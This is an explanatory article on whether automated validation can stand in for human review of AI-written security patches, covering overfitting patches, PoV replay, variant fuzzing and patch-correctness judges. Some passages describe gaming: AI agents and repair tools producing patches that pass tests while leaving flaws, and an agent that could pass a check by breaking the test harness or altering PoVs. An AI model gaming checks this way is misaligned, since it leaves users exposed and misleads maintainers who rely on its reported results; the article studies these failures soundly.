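# Automated validation as a substitute for human review of AI-written security patches

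## What must be decided before a security patch is accepted

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets attackers do something the program's owners did not intend, such as read other people's data or run code they choose. A patch is a change to the source code that fixes the flaw. It reaches users only after someone merges it into the project's official code, and in most projects a maintainer (one of the people responsible for that code) reads it first. AI systems now write patches faster than maintainers can read them. Researchers and software companies have responded with automated checks that run on every patch, but it is not yet settled whether a patch that passes them still needs human review.

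### A missing length check

Take an invented photo-sharing site. A photo file can carry a caption, and the file states how long its caption is. The site's code, written in C, sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption and then copies in however many bytes the file states:

```c
char caption[64];
int n = read_length(file);      /* the length that the file states */
fread(caption, 1, n, file);     /* copies n bytes, however large n is */
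```

The code never compares `n` with 64, so an attacker who uploads a file with a 5,000-byte caption makes the program write far past the end of the caption's memory, over whatever is stored next to it. That file is a *proof of vulnerability* (PoV), an input or small program that triggers a flaw. The *root cause* is the faulty code or assumption that makes the flaw possible. In this example it is one line above the crash, where the code uses a number supplied by the uploader without checking it. In real software, the root cause and the crash can be far apart. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey; Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses separate terms for the lines where a vulnerability resides and the lines that a developer has to change.

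The overrun may cause no visible trouble on an ordinary run. To detect it, developers compile the program with a *sanitizer*, instrumentation that stops the program and reports an error if the program does something unsafe, such as writing outside a buffer. They often find files like the attacker's by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. A fuzzer needs a *harness*, a small program that feeds each input to the code under test, so that the caption reader can run repeatedly without the website. Many fuzzers also use feedback from earlier inputs to create new ones. *Fuzz testing*, part of the documentation for Google's Fuchsia operating system, explains that the fuzzing engine records which inputs reach new parts of the code and builds its next inputs from those.

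Now suppose an AI system proposes four patches.

| Patch | Effect on the site |
|---|---|
| Refuse the caption if `n` equals 5,000 | Blocks the one known attack file. A length of 5,001 still works. |
| Refuse the caption if `n` is greater than 64 | Blocks large lengths. A negative length gets past the comparison, and `fread` then treats it as an enormous one. |
| Refuse every caption | Closes the hole and removes the feature. |
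| Refuse the caption if `n` is negative or greater than 64 | Blocks every bad length and keeps every caption that fits. |

Suppose also that the site's *regression suite*, the tests the project had before the fix, uploads a few photos without captions. All four patches compile, stop the known attack file and pass the tests. Each is therefore a *plausible patch*, one that passes every check available when its author wrote it. Only the last is a *correct patch*, which removes the flaw, adds no new one and keeps the intended behaviour. The other three are *overfitting patches*, which are plausible but not correct.

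People make these mistakes in real code. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a flaw in a Linux file system, listed as CVE-2012-0038 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The first patch compared a count with a maximum, but the code stored the count as a signed number, so some values became negative and passed the check. The complete fix took another 18 days.

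*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives a real example of a patch that refuses everything. In OpenSC, a smart-card library, a missing upper bound let a name select a slot outside an array. The candidate patch got a condition backwards and rejected every valid name. It still built and passed the project's tests, and it stopped the crash because the program now refused all names and never reached the faulty line.

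### Three conditions for a fix

*SoK* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 79 papers on automated vulnerability repair, sets three conditions for an effective security fix. The patch must fix the given vulnerability, introduce no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserve the program's original functionality. The survey cites an earlier study that found about 12% of security patches defective: 7% did not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduced a new one.

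The first condition comes closest to being directly testable, because the tester can run the PoV again. The tester then needs an *oracle*, a rule for deciding whether the run passed or failed. For memory errors, the sanitizer supplies an oracle that works on every program, since no program should write outside its own buffers, and the tester doesn't need to know what the program is meant to do.

If the attack still works, the patch has failed, but if it doesn't, the tester has learned about only one file, and the condition covers every file an attacker might send. Some kinds of flaw also lack a ready oracle. When Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *x.js*, collected working attacks on JavaScript packages, such as ones that inject commands or reach forbidden files, they had no sanitizer to use. They built an oracle from tools that trace the attacker's data through the program and checks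 that the attack had its effect.

A sanitizer also helps with the second condition if the new flaw is a memory error. But the tester has no PoV for a flaw that hasn't been found, and so can only search for one. A patch that accidentally shows users each other's private photos doesn't cause a crash or trigger a sanitizer, and recognising the flaw requires knowing that the photos are private.

The third condition depends entirely on intent. "Original functionality" cannot mean everything the old program did, since that includes the vulnerability. Sarker and Lahiri use the old program's behaviour on harmless inputs as a stand-in, but they found maintainers changing that behaviour on purpose. Another OpenSC fix stopped the program from using memory it had already released, and also made it return an error in a case where the old code had continued without crashing. An automated comparison of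 the two versions flags this deliberate change just as it would flag an accidental one.

The photo site has the same gap. A patch could make it refuse a 70-byte caption or cut the caption to 64 bytes. Either change fixes the vulnerability, and *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for patches written by AI agents, counts both refusing a bad input and handling it safely as secure. Choosing which behavior the site's users should get is a product decision, and it may not be recorded anywhere in the code.

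### The usual order of the checks

Few pipelines run every step below, and some run the tests before the search for variants, but the usual order is roughly this:

1. Build the patched program, which weeds out patches that do not compile.
2. Replay the PoV against the patched program, usually with a sanitizer on, and require that the attack no longer works.
3. Search for variants by fuzzing from the PoV, in case a neighbouring input still triggers the flaw.
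4. Run the regression suite and, where one exists, the *developer's test*, a test that the maintainers added together with their own fix.
5. Compare behaviour by *differential testing*, which means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing what they do; the second version is either the old program or a *reference patch*, a fix that the tester takes as correct.
6. Apply any formal check, which tries to prove mathematically that the patched program has some stated property.
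7. Accept the patch or reject it.

Early repair agents often stopped after the replay. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security agents that find and fix flaws on their own, reports that this missed variants and broken features, and that later systems added fuzzers and test suites.

A team fixing a new flaw cannot use all of these steps. The developer's test and the reference patch both come from a fix that maintainers have already written. Researchers who study old vulnerabilities have such a fix, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that it does not exist during live maintenance. An accuracy figure that relies on it therefore uses information that a team fixing a new flaw would not have.

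What the patch writer saw also matters. An AI system that gets a failure report after each attempt can keep revising until the checks pass, so the final pass is weaker evidence than it looks. A *held-out check* is a check the patch writer could not see while writing the patch. Wu and colleagues apply this definition strictly and don't count a test as held out if its results influence the choice of patch, even if its code is hidden.

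Some pipelines add a *model judge*, a language model that decides whether a patch is correct. *The History Is the Detector* (2026), which describes a system that confirms flaws and then repairs them, rules out letting the model that wrote a patch judge it, because that model "cannot certify its own fix".

### Filtering, ranking and certifying

The same checks can serve quite different purposes, and claims about "automated validation" tend to blur them.

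Filtering removes bad patches before a person reviews the rest. GitHub's Agentic Autofix, which writes fixes for security alerts in customers' code, re-runs GitHub's detection engines and the project's tests on each fix. Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president of product management at the company, told Zorz (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, that GitHub is responsible for the quality of its suggestions but that "customers decide what gets merged". Google's *Abstain and Validate* (2025) likewise describes using builds, tests and a model judge to filter patches before developers see them. When Zorz suggested that an agent might open 2,000 merge requests overnight and move the bottleneck to review, Oliveira replied that GitHub groups the fixes and the customer sets the pace. This makes the queue more orderly, but a person must still review the fixes in it.

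Ranking puts the most promising patch first. Li and colleagues give the example of S3, a repair tool that orders candidate patches by six measures of how far each departs from the buggy code. The top patch may still be wrong, and the developer finds that out by reading it.

Certifying a patch means merging it on the strength of the checks, without human review. Only this use of the checks replaces review, and it relies on them much more heavily. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) notes that a patch can pass the replay, the tests and the fuzzing while the flaw stays reachable by another path through the program. It adds that expert review is usually reliable on this point but too laborious for the present backlog. *SoK* (2026) studied the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and reports that some patches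 passed all automatic validation but had errors that only manual review caught. A reviewer may stop such a patch if the checks serve only as a filter, but under certification it is merged.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A pipeline can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* is passing an incorrect patch, such as the one that doesn't handle negative caption lengths. *False rejection* is failing a correct patch, perhaps because a test checks for the exact wording of an error message.

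Either error is easy to avoid on its own. A pipeline that rejects every patch never accepts a bad one, and it can look accurate. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 plausible patches, of which 83 were correct and 1,905 were overfitting. A check that rejected all of them would be right about 96% of the time, but it would also reject every correct patch, so no bug would be fixed. An evaluation therefore has to report both error rates.

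False rejection wastes a good repair and leaves the flaw open while someone finds another fix. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues recount, the top-ranked patch from ten repair tools was correct in 176 cases. After filtering with PATCH-SIM, which tends to reject patches that change how already passing tests run, 127 of these were left. A newer method, PRISM, raised the count to 185 and cut the number of patches a person had to inspect before reaching a correct one from 609 to 537. Reducing false rejections can mean accepting more bad patches, but a better check can reduce both errors.

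Users run into an ordinary bug again and complain if its patch fails, but if a faulty security patch is accepted, the site goes on working. The project has recorded the flaw as closed and told users in a public advisory that the new version is safe, so only attackers have a reason to look again. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, call a fix that silences the PoV but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying flaw. "Strictly" is a slight overstatement, since even a bad patch stops people who can only copy the published attack, but they are right about the false assurance.

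Afonso and colleagues re-ran their attacks on package versions that advisories listed as patched, and in 94 cases the attack still worked. Some of those are probably clerical errors, such as an advisory that names the wrong version, so the researchers tried again on the latest release of each package. The attacks still worked on two packages, one with more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other with more than 500,000. Every advisory listed those releases as safe, so users who had updated were still exposed and had no way of knowing it.

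It is hard to say how often this happens, because only failures that somebody noticed can be counted. Among 25,113 catalogued vulnerabilities with open-source patches, Qi and colleagues found 641 (about 2.6%) with an incomplete fix that needed a follow-up. Of the 518 for which they give the time from first patch to last, 182 took more than a day and 37 took more than a month. An incomplete patch in a public repository can also give attackers a clue about where to look.

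A pipeline does not have to accept or reject every patch. Wu and colleagues recommend recording "uncertain" as a separate outcome, whereas many evaluations force such cases into one category or the other. A pipeline used for certification could then merge the patches it can certify and send the uncertain ones to a maintainer. How much reading this saves depends on how many patches are uncertain.

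## Why passing the tests does not make a patch correct

Wrong patches that pass every check were a problem before AI coding systems existed. Around 2015, researchers in automated program repair, who build programs that fix bugs in other programs, documented this problem in fixes for ordinary bugs. Much of what they learned applies to security patches.

Many automated program repair tools use *generate-and-validate*. The user supplies a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. The tool estimates which lines are at fault, mostly from what runs during the failing test, then makes a small edit there and runs the tests. If any test fails, it tries another edit. GenProg, a prominent early tool, could only delete code or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program, and it kept recombining its more successful edits until one passed every test. These tools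 have only the tests to indicate what the program should do, so they accept an edit that passes by accident as readily as a real repair.

### More patches pass than are correct

Only some of the edits a tool could try are plausible, meaning that they pass the tests. The correct patches are a smaller group within the plausible ones, assuming the tests are right (a bad test can fail a correct patch). If a tool stops at the first plausible patch, the chance that this patch is correct depends on what fraction of the plausible patches are correct.

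Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted correct patches and wrong patches that passed all the tests for two tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real bugs in eight large open-source programs. They tried 16 versions of the search space (the set of patches a tool considers), some allowing more kinds of edit or more places to make them. For 45 of the bugs, no version contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no version contained more than one, and the most for any bug was four. Wrong patches that passed all the tests were typically hundreds to a thousand times more common than correct ones, except in PHP, where they were only tens of times more common. Long and Rinard attribute PHP's lower ratio to its test suite, which had about ten times as many tests as any other in the study.

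Giving tools more edits to choose from put correct patches within reach for more bugs, but the tools often found fewer correct patches. The extra candidates used up testing time, and wrong patches that passed the tests often came up before the right one. Information from outside the tests was more useful. Prophet first tries the candidates that most resemble successful patches written by people. Its basic search space contained a correct patch for 19 bugs, and for 15 of those, the first patch it found that passed the tests was correct.

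Some tools compute a patch from logical constraints instead of searching for one. Le, Thung and colleagues found that these tools also overfit, which is unsurprising because the constraints commonly come from the tests.

### Patches that deleted the feature

Early studies of automatic patch generation reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs, AE fixed 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair fixed all 24 that its developers tried. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined these patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They re-ran each patch on the original test inputs, compared the outputs with the right answers, and worked out what the patches with correct outputs did.

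| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Equivalent to a single deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Most of GenProg's patches did not actually pass their tests, but were recorded as passing because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and did not check the image. PHP's test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could break the script. If the script crashed, GenProg counted it as a pass.

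Nearly all the plausible patches amounted to removing a piece of code or making a function return early. Often, only one test exercised the buggy feature, so a tool could pass every test by disabling it. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It produced plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, which was at least as good as any of the three tools it was compared with.

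Some of the deletions were dangerous. One libtiff bug was a badly written check against integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The tests included a case where the check was triggered by mistake but none where it was needed, so the tools removed it. That reopened CVE-2006-2025, an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code of their choosing.

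Qi and colleagues also repaired the test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, GenProg produced no patches. This is a dismal repair result, but for a pipeline that merges patches without review, no patch is much better than a wrong one. It also means that better tests can only reject bad patches, and a person or tool still has to produce a good one.

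### Scoring patches on withheld tests

Qi and colleagues judged patches largely by analysing each one. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues gave the repair tool one set of tests and scored its patches on another, so that the measure did not rely on anyone's judgement.

This requires programs with two good, independent test suites, which are rare. The researchers found such programs in a first-year programming course, where students had submitted 998 buggy versions of six small C assignments. For each assignment, the instructor had written one suite from the requirements. The researchers produced the other mainly by running KLEE on a model solution. KLEE is a tool that finds inputs to reach each of a program's branches. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) then repaired the programs using the instructor's tests.

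Every patch passed all the instructor's tests, since the tools discarded any that didn't. On the withheld tests, the median patch from either tool passed 75%. Patches did worse when the tool had only a sample of the instructor's tests. When a program passed most of its tests before the repair, both tools tended to break more of the withheld tests than they fixed. This is a concern for mature software, which usually passes nearly all of its tests.

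Surprisingly, patches built on the KLEE tests did far worse on the instructor's tests than patches built on the instructor's tests did on the KLEE tests. The KLEE suite covered every branch of the model solution, so code coverage is evidently a poor guide to how well tests describe what the program should do.

The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, and their final versions still failed some of the withheld tests. The tools did about as well as the students, which is a low standard, and the model solutions are only 13 to 24 lines long. The 75% figure therefore does not apply to a browser or an operating system, though the method of scoring on withheld tests can still be used there.

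### Incomplete repair and broken behaviour

A patch can overfit in two ways. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, divide a program's possible inputs into those that the bug affects and those that already work. *Incomplete fixing* means the patched program still mishandles some of the affected inputs, and *regression introduction* means it mishandles inputs that used to work. On the photo site, refusing only captions of exactly 5,000 bytes is an incomplete fix, and refusing every caption is a regression.

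A correct security patch must remove the vulnerability and keep the program's intended behaviour. An incomplete fix fails the first condition, and a regression fails the second. The scheme has no separate category for a patch that opens a new vulnerability, which would count as a regression on the inputs that trigger the new flaw.

Yu and colleagues looked for both kinds of overfitting in patches from Nopol, which repairs faulty conditions in Java programs. Nopol produced patches for 42 of 224 real bugs, and the researchers ran thousands of automatically generated tests on most of them, taking the expected results from the developers' fixed versions. The tests exposed overfitting in 26 patches. Thirteen were incomplete and 19 broke something that had worked, with six counted in both groups. The tests exposed no failures in the other 16 patches, but the researchers read them and found only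 two correct.

Letting Nopol use generated tests while it wrote patches reduced the broken behaviour in 16 of the 19 patches that had it. It changed the completeness of only four patches, making two more complete and two less complete.

A test generator can generate inputs, but during a live repair it has no fixed version of the program to use as an oracle, so it records the buggy program's current output as the expected answer. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a calculator whose addition function subtracts when the first number is 10. For 5 and 5, the generator records 10, which makes a useful test. For 10 and 8, it records 2, and a patch can pass that test only by preserving the bug. Generated tests therefore help protect behaviour that already works, but they are poor at showing whether the bug is fully gone. Memory-safety flaws are an exception because the sanitizer provides the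 oracle.

### A check that guided the patch

Passing a test is evidence that a patch is correct only if a wrong patch would probably have failed. Once a tool has used the test to discard candidates, every remaining candidate passes it, whether correct or not. Smith and colleagues therefore needed a second test suite, one the tool had not used, to evaluate the patches.

Language models have made candidate patches much better, but a patch that passes the tests can still be wrong. *DynaFix* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs the tests and records the values of variables and the path taken through the code. It gives this record to a model, tests the model's patch and repeats the cycle if the patch fails. The record helps with real repairs. In one example, a running total of squared numbers turns negative, which is impossible unless the total has overflowed, so the model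 can fix the overflow instead of guessing. But the system uses the same tests to guide the patch and to decide whether to accept it.

A test hidden from the patch writer isn't always independent evidence. Wu and colleagues point out that if one model writes both the patch and a new test, both may reflect the same misreading of the bug report. And a test that the developers kept hidden may have been in the model's training data.

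The number of attempts also matters, even when the check returns only pass or fail. Suppose a tool tries to patch 100 bugs. One in five of its candidate patches is correct for half of the bugs, and none is correct for the other half, as with most of Long and Rinard's bugs. The check passes every correct patch and only 2% of wrong ones, and the tool accepts the first candidate that passes.

With one candidate per bug, the easier half yields 50 × 0.2 = 10 correct patches and 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 false acceptances, on average. The harder half adds 50 × 0.02 = 1 more false acceptance. If the tool may try more candidates, the totals grow like this:

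| Candidates allowed per bug | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 15% |
| 10 | 42 | 13 | 23% |
| 100 | 46 | 47 | 50% |

The check is equally strict in every row. The first few extra attempts are worthwhile because they fix many of the easier bugs. After that, few easier bugs remain, and each further attempt at a harder bug is another chance for a wrong patch to pass. If that chance is 2% per candidate, the chance that at least one wrong patch passes within 100 candidates is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

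These calculations treat the candidates as independent. A model that keeps proposing the same few patches would accumulate errors more slowly, and one that learns from each failure might accumulate them faster. Either way, an error rate from a trial with one candidate per bug is a poor guide to the error rate of a system that tries a hundred.

### Programs that judge patches

Researchers have built many programs that try to separate correct patches from overfitting ones when the tests can't. Some run the patched program on new tests, some look for suspicious features in the patch's code, and some are classifiers that learn from patches people have already labelled. *ComPass* (2026), a recent classifier, counts a patch as correct only if it is equivalent in meaning to the developer's intended fix. Model judges are also part of this research.

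In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) had 35 professional developers judge 189 patches from eight repair tools, so that their labels could be used to check how far generated tests can be trusted. Five developers compared each patch with the original developers' fix. A majority judged 152 patches incorrect and 35 correct, and there was no majority on the other two.

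The researchers then ran two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, on the same patches. DiffTGen exposed 27 incorrect patches and Randoop 31. Together they exposed 51, about a third of the incorrect patches. No patch that the developers had called correct failed the generated tests, so a failure was strong evidence that a patch was incorrect. Passing was weak evidence that a patch was correct, because 101 of the 136 patches that passed both sets of tests were incorrect. Both generators also had the advantage of using the human fix as a reference.

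Le and colleagues also checked expert labels. The researchers who built the repair tools had already judged these patches, and they agreed with the developers' majority on about 89% of them. But most of the patches were plainly wrong and easy to agree on. A majority of the developers rejected 10 of the 45 patches that the tool builders had called correct. The developers were fallible too. When Le and colleagues asked some who had disagreed with the majority to look again, five of the eight who replied changed their minds.

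Later detectors reported better scores, often on collections that mixed patches from different experiments or added human-written fixes to balance the numbers. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, tested six detectors on patches that repair tools had produced under equal conditions. They compared each detector with a developer who simply reads the plausible patches in random order. If *K* of *N* patches are correct and the developer reads *n* of them, the chance of meeting at least one correct patch is

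1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With five patches, two of them correct, reading two at random gives a 70% chance.

Reading patches at random beat using the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector. One reason may be that there were few patches to read. In an earlier experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, each tool produced a median of two distinct patches per bug. The learned detectors were good at discarding overfitting patches, and the ones that run the program were good at recognising correct patches, but none did both well. The comparison measures reading effort, so it doesn't show whether a detector could certify a patch without a human reader. Still, a detector that often can't beat chance at pointing a developer to a good patch is unlikely to be able to replace the developer.

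### What changes with language models

Current models write far better patches than GenProg did, and they no longer typically fail by deleting the feature. Much of the evidence on how often their patches overfit comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives a system a real bug report and a copy of the project's code, then tests its patch.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that the benchmark skipped test files the maintainers had not changed in their own fix, so a patch could break older tests and still count as a success. The study also found patches that passed the benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the maintainers' fix, sometimes because they made additional changes.

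*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, in two ways. It added tests for code that the existing ones did not reach, and it used plausible but deliberately wrong patches to find out which mistakes the tests would miss. The strengthened tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

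One wrong patch in five is a much lower rate than GenProg's 105 in 110, though the two figures come from different bugs and tests. It is still far too high to justify merging patches unread. The change in ranking also matters, because it means the original tests could not reliably show which agent was best. Wu and colleagues warn that extra tests can also fail valid alternatives, so some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable.

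Repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, are closer to security work. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports a manual check of 31 patches written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. All 31 stopped the crash they were meant to fix, but only 10 had the same effect as the developers' fix, as far as the researchers could tell. Seven changed the right functions without properly addressing the root cause, and 14 bore little or no resemblance to the developers' fix. The researchers note that results for CrashFixer, another kernel repair system, were split in similar proportions.

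Resemblance to the developers' patch is a rough standard for correctness. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed textually from the developers' versions, and some of those changed a different part of the program. A few of the 14 could therefore be valid repairs. The seven patches in the right functions are still incorrect, because they stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

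## Checking that the flaw is gone: replaying the attack and searching for variants

Once the patched program builds, a pipeline usually checks whether the known attack still works on it. The PoV already exists, so replaying it takes little work, and a patch that fails can go back to its author. A pass is harder to interpret, because something other than the patch may have prevented the crash.

### Replaying the attack

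A careful replay has four steps:

1. Run the PoV on the old version and confirm that the flaw appears.
2. Apply the patch and rebuild the program.
3. Run the same PoV in the same environment and check that the flaw no longer appears.
4. Remove the patch, rebuild, and run the PoV a third time to check that the flaw returns.

The first step guards against a PoV that never worked. On the photo site, someone may have saved the attack file incorrectly or compiled the program without the sanitizer. The old version then runs without an error, and so does every patched version, even if the patch changes nothing.

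The fourth step comes from *The History Is the Detector*, which calls a one-sided replay weak because the PoV may stop working for a reason unrelated to the patch. Suppose the test machine's disk fills up after the first step, so the program quits before it opens the photo. The third step then looks like a success. The fourth step shows that the patch didn't stop the attack, because the attack still fails with the patch removed.

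The fourth step catches only some broken builds, although the paper also presents it as protection against them. If the patch stops the program from starting, removing the patch lets it start again, and the flaw returns as expected. The patch that refuses every caption also passes all four steps. A pipeline therefore needs separate evidence that the patched program runs and still works as intended.

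*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the attack against the old and patched versions side by side, in two containers (isolated environments on one machine) that differed only in the patch. The best of the 12 language models tested stopped the attack for 5 of 23 Python vulnerabilities, so replay alone rejected most of the repairs. Those models were given only the affected files and could not run anything. Current agents can build and test their work, and the strongest ones nearly always pass. *PatchBench* reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed the replay on 97.3% of 300 C and C++ tasks from an older benchmark. When almost all of an agent's patches pass, the replay does little to separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

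### Runs that settle nothing

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a repair system in which one AI agent attacks the patches that another writes. The system labels each run of a PoV *reproduced* if the flaw appears, *blocked* if the PoV runs properly and the flaw does not appear, and *inconclusive* if the run establishes neither, for instance because of a timeout, a failed build or a missing harness.

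A pipeline with only two outcomes must count inconclusive runs as either blocked or reproduced. If it counts them as blocked, an agent can pass the check by breaking the harness, even unintentionally. Counting them as reproduced would reject good patches whenever the test machine has trouble. P2PATCH gives no credit for an inconclusive run, so a patch passes only if the PoV ran and the flaw did not appear.

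The system also saves a copy of the PoVs before the patch-writing agent starts work, and afterwards it undoes any change the agent made to them. It protects the program's source code from the attacking agent in the same way, since that agent could otherwise weaken the program to create an easy attack.

Some flaws appear only on some runs, for example when they depend on the order in which two threads access the same memory. Suppose a PoV triggers such a flaw in one run out of five. A patch that does nothing then passes a single replay 80% of the time. It passes *k* replays in a row with probability 0.8ᵏ, which first falls below 5% at 14 replays. The tester also has to run the unpatched program many times to estimate that one-in-five rate. Even 14 passes in a row can be misleading if the patch changes the program's timing, because the flaw may only have become rarer.

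PatchBench takes a similar precaution when it compares outputs. It runs the program with the reference patch three times on each harmless input and discards any input whose output varies.

### A compiler fault that crashes the virtual machine

A PoV shows where a program crashes, which can be far from the root cause. PatchBench illustrates this with CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language.

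mruby's compiler translates a Ruby program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. The two parts have to agree on how a function call passes its arguments. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments to work out which arrangement to expect.

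Some assignments pass two arguments on top of the ordinary ones: a keyword argument and the value to be assigned. In those cases the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, since 13 + 2 = 15. One line of the compiler correctly sets the limit to 13, but a later line compares the count with 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the following happens:

1. The compiler compares 13 with 14 and decides not to pack.
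2. It passes 15 arguments in separate slots.
3. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments and expects to find an array.
4. It treats an ordinary value as the address of an array and reads memory that it should not.

The sanitizer stops the program at the fourth step and prints the *crash stack*, the list of functions active at that moment. The compiler has already finished by then, so the function that contains the mistake is not on the list.

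mruby's developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value really is an array. This stopped the PoV, so the patch passed the replay, but the compiler still produced bad bytecode. Several routines in the virtual machine read arguments, and the agent had guarded only one of them. The guard also fails if the first argument happens to be a genuine array. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the whole list of arguments, and the program carries on with the wrong values. A sanitizer doesn't report this, because nothing unsafe has happened to memory.

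On the same 300 tasks, 81% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash stack. That is often the right place, and Wang, Basque and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 60% of fixes were made there. But for 92 of the tasks, the developers fixed the flaw outside the crash stack, and 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks still changed a function on the stack and passed the replay.

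### Patches that leave the root cause in place

Wang, Basque and colleagues argue that the usual automated checks, including replay, the project's tests and fuzzing, are "complete but not sound". They mean that these checks can show a patch is bad but cannot guarantee that it is good.

They measured the gap on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, using Codex and their own repair agent, Kumushi, both running GPT-5.2. The two agents produced 349 patches that compiled, stopped the PoV and passed the project's tests. The researchers then ran a fuzzer for 12 hours on each vulnerability to produce variants of the attack, and 44 of the patches failed on at least one variant. Three reviewers examined each of the other 305 patches and judged 57 to be *symptom fixes*, which prevent or reduce the crash without repairing the underlying defect. The most common kind of symptom fix, with 20 cases,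 was a guard at the crash site like the one in mruby.

A symptom fix isn't necessarily open to attack. In libsndfile, an audio library, a malformed file header could send a decoding loop past the end of its buffer. Kumushi's patch rejects such a file when the program reads the header, while Codex's patch checks each write inside the loop. The researchers classed Codex's patch as a symptom fix, and the program does still decode the malformed file, but checking every write may well prevent the overflow. The reviewers, graduate students in software security, also disagreed fairly often. Any two of them gave the same label to about 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's. The 57 patches appeared to leave the cause in place, but nobody built working attacks against them.

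Even an agent designed to look for root causes can miss one. Another mruby flaw in the study also originated in the compiler and caused a crash in the virtual machine. Kumushi added a guard in the virtual machine. Codex wrote a small tool to display the bytecode, used it to trace the error back to the compiler, and fixed it there. Both patches passed every automated check.

### Searching for variants

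A tester can use fuzzing to look for other inputs that trigger the same flaw. The fuzzer makes new inputs by changing existing ones, called *seeds*, and the PoV is an obvious seed because it already reaches the faulty code.

PatchBench combines two kinds of search, each lasting ten minutes. The *directed* search starts from the PoV and follows its path through the program up to some branch, then diverges. The *undirected* search starts from a small set of inputs and explores as much of the program as possible. The directed search found a median of 33 new variants per vulnerability, and the undirected search found 4. The three best agents on PatchBench stopped more than 97% of the original attacks, but only 75% to 82% of their patches also stopped all the variants.

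PatchBench and the Kumushi study both used the unpatched program to find variants of the attack, then replayed them on the patched one. Every variant found this way is already known to work against the unpatched program. But because the search doesn't use the patch, it can't target cases the patch overlooks or new mistakes in the code it adds. Fuzzing the patched program directly can target both.

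Some crashes found while searching for variants will come from unrelated bugs. PatchBench removes these by keeping only inputs that crash the unpatched program but not the one with the reference patch. A team fixing a new flaw has no reference patch, so someone has to work out what caused each crash. Otherwise, the team may reject a good patch because of a bug the patch was never meant to fix.

The two studies also chose very different time limits, ten minutes and 12 hours. A longer run can reach more code. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) fuzzed libjpeg-turbo, an image library, for a week. The fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, 87.2% after an hour and 97.1% after a day. A search that starts from a PoV has less code to explore, but ten minutes is still short.

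Longer runs bring diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs. With exponentially more machines, a fuzzer covers the same code exponentially faster but reaches new code only linearly faster, so each doubling of the machines brings roughly the same small gain. Finding new vulnerabilities therefore takes much more computing power than finding known ones again.

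A fuzzer cannot find bugs in code that it cannot reach, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage*, so running it longer doesn't help if the harness never calls the faulty code. Suppose the photo site's programmers made the same length mistake in the code that reads album titles. A harness that calls only the caption reader will never find that mistake, so a patch to the caption reader can pass a week of fuzzing while the same attack still works through album titles.

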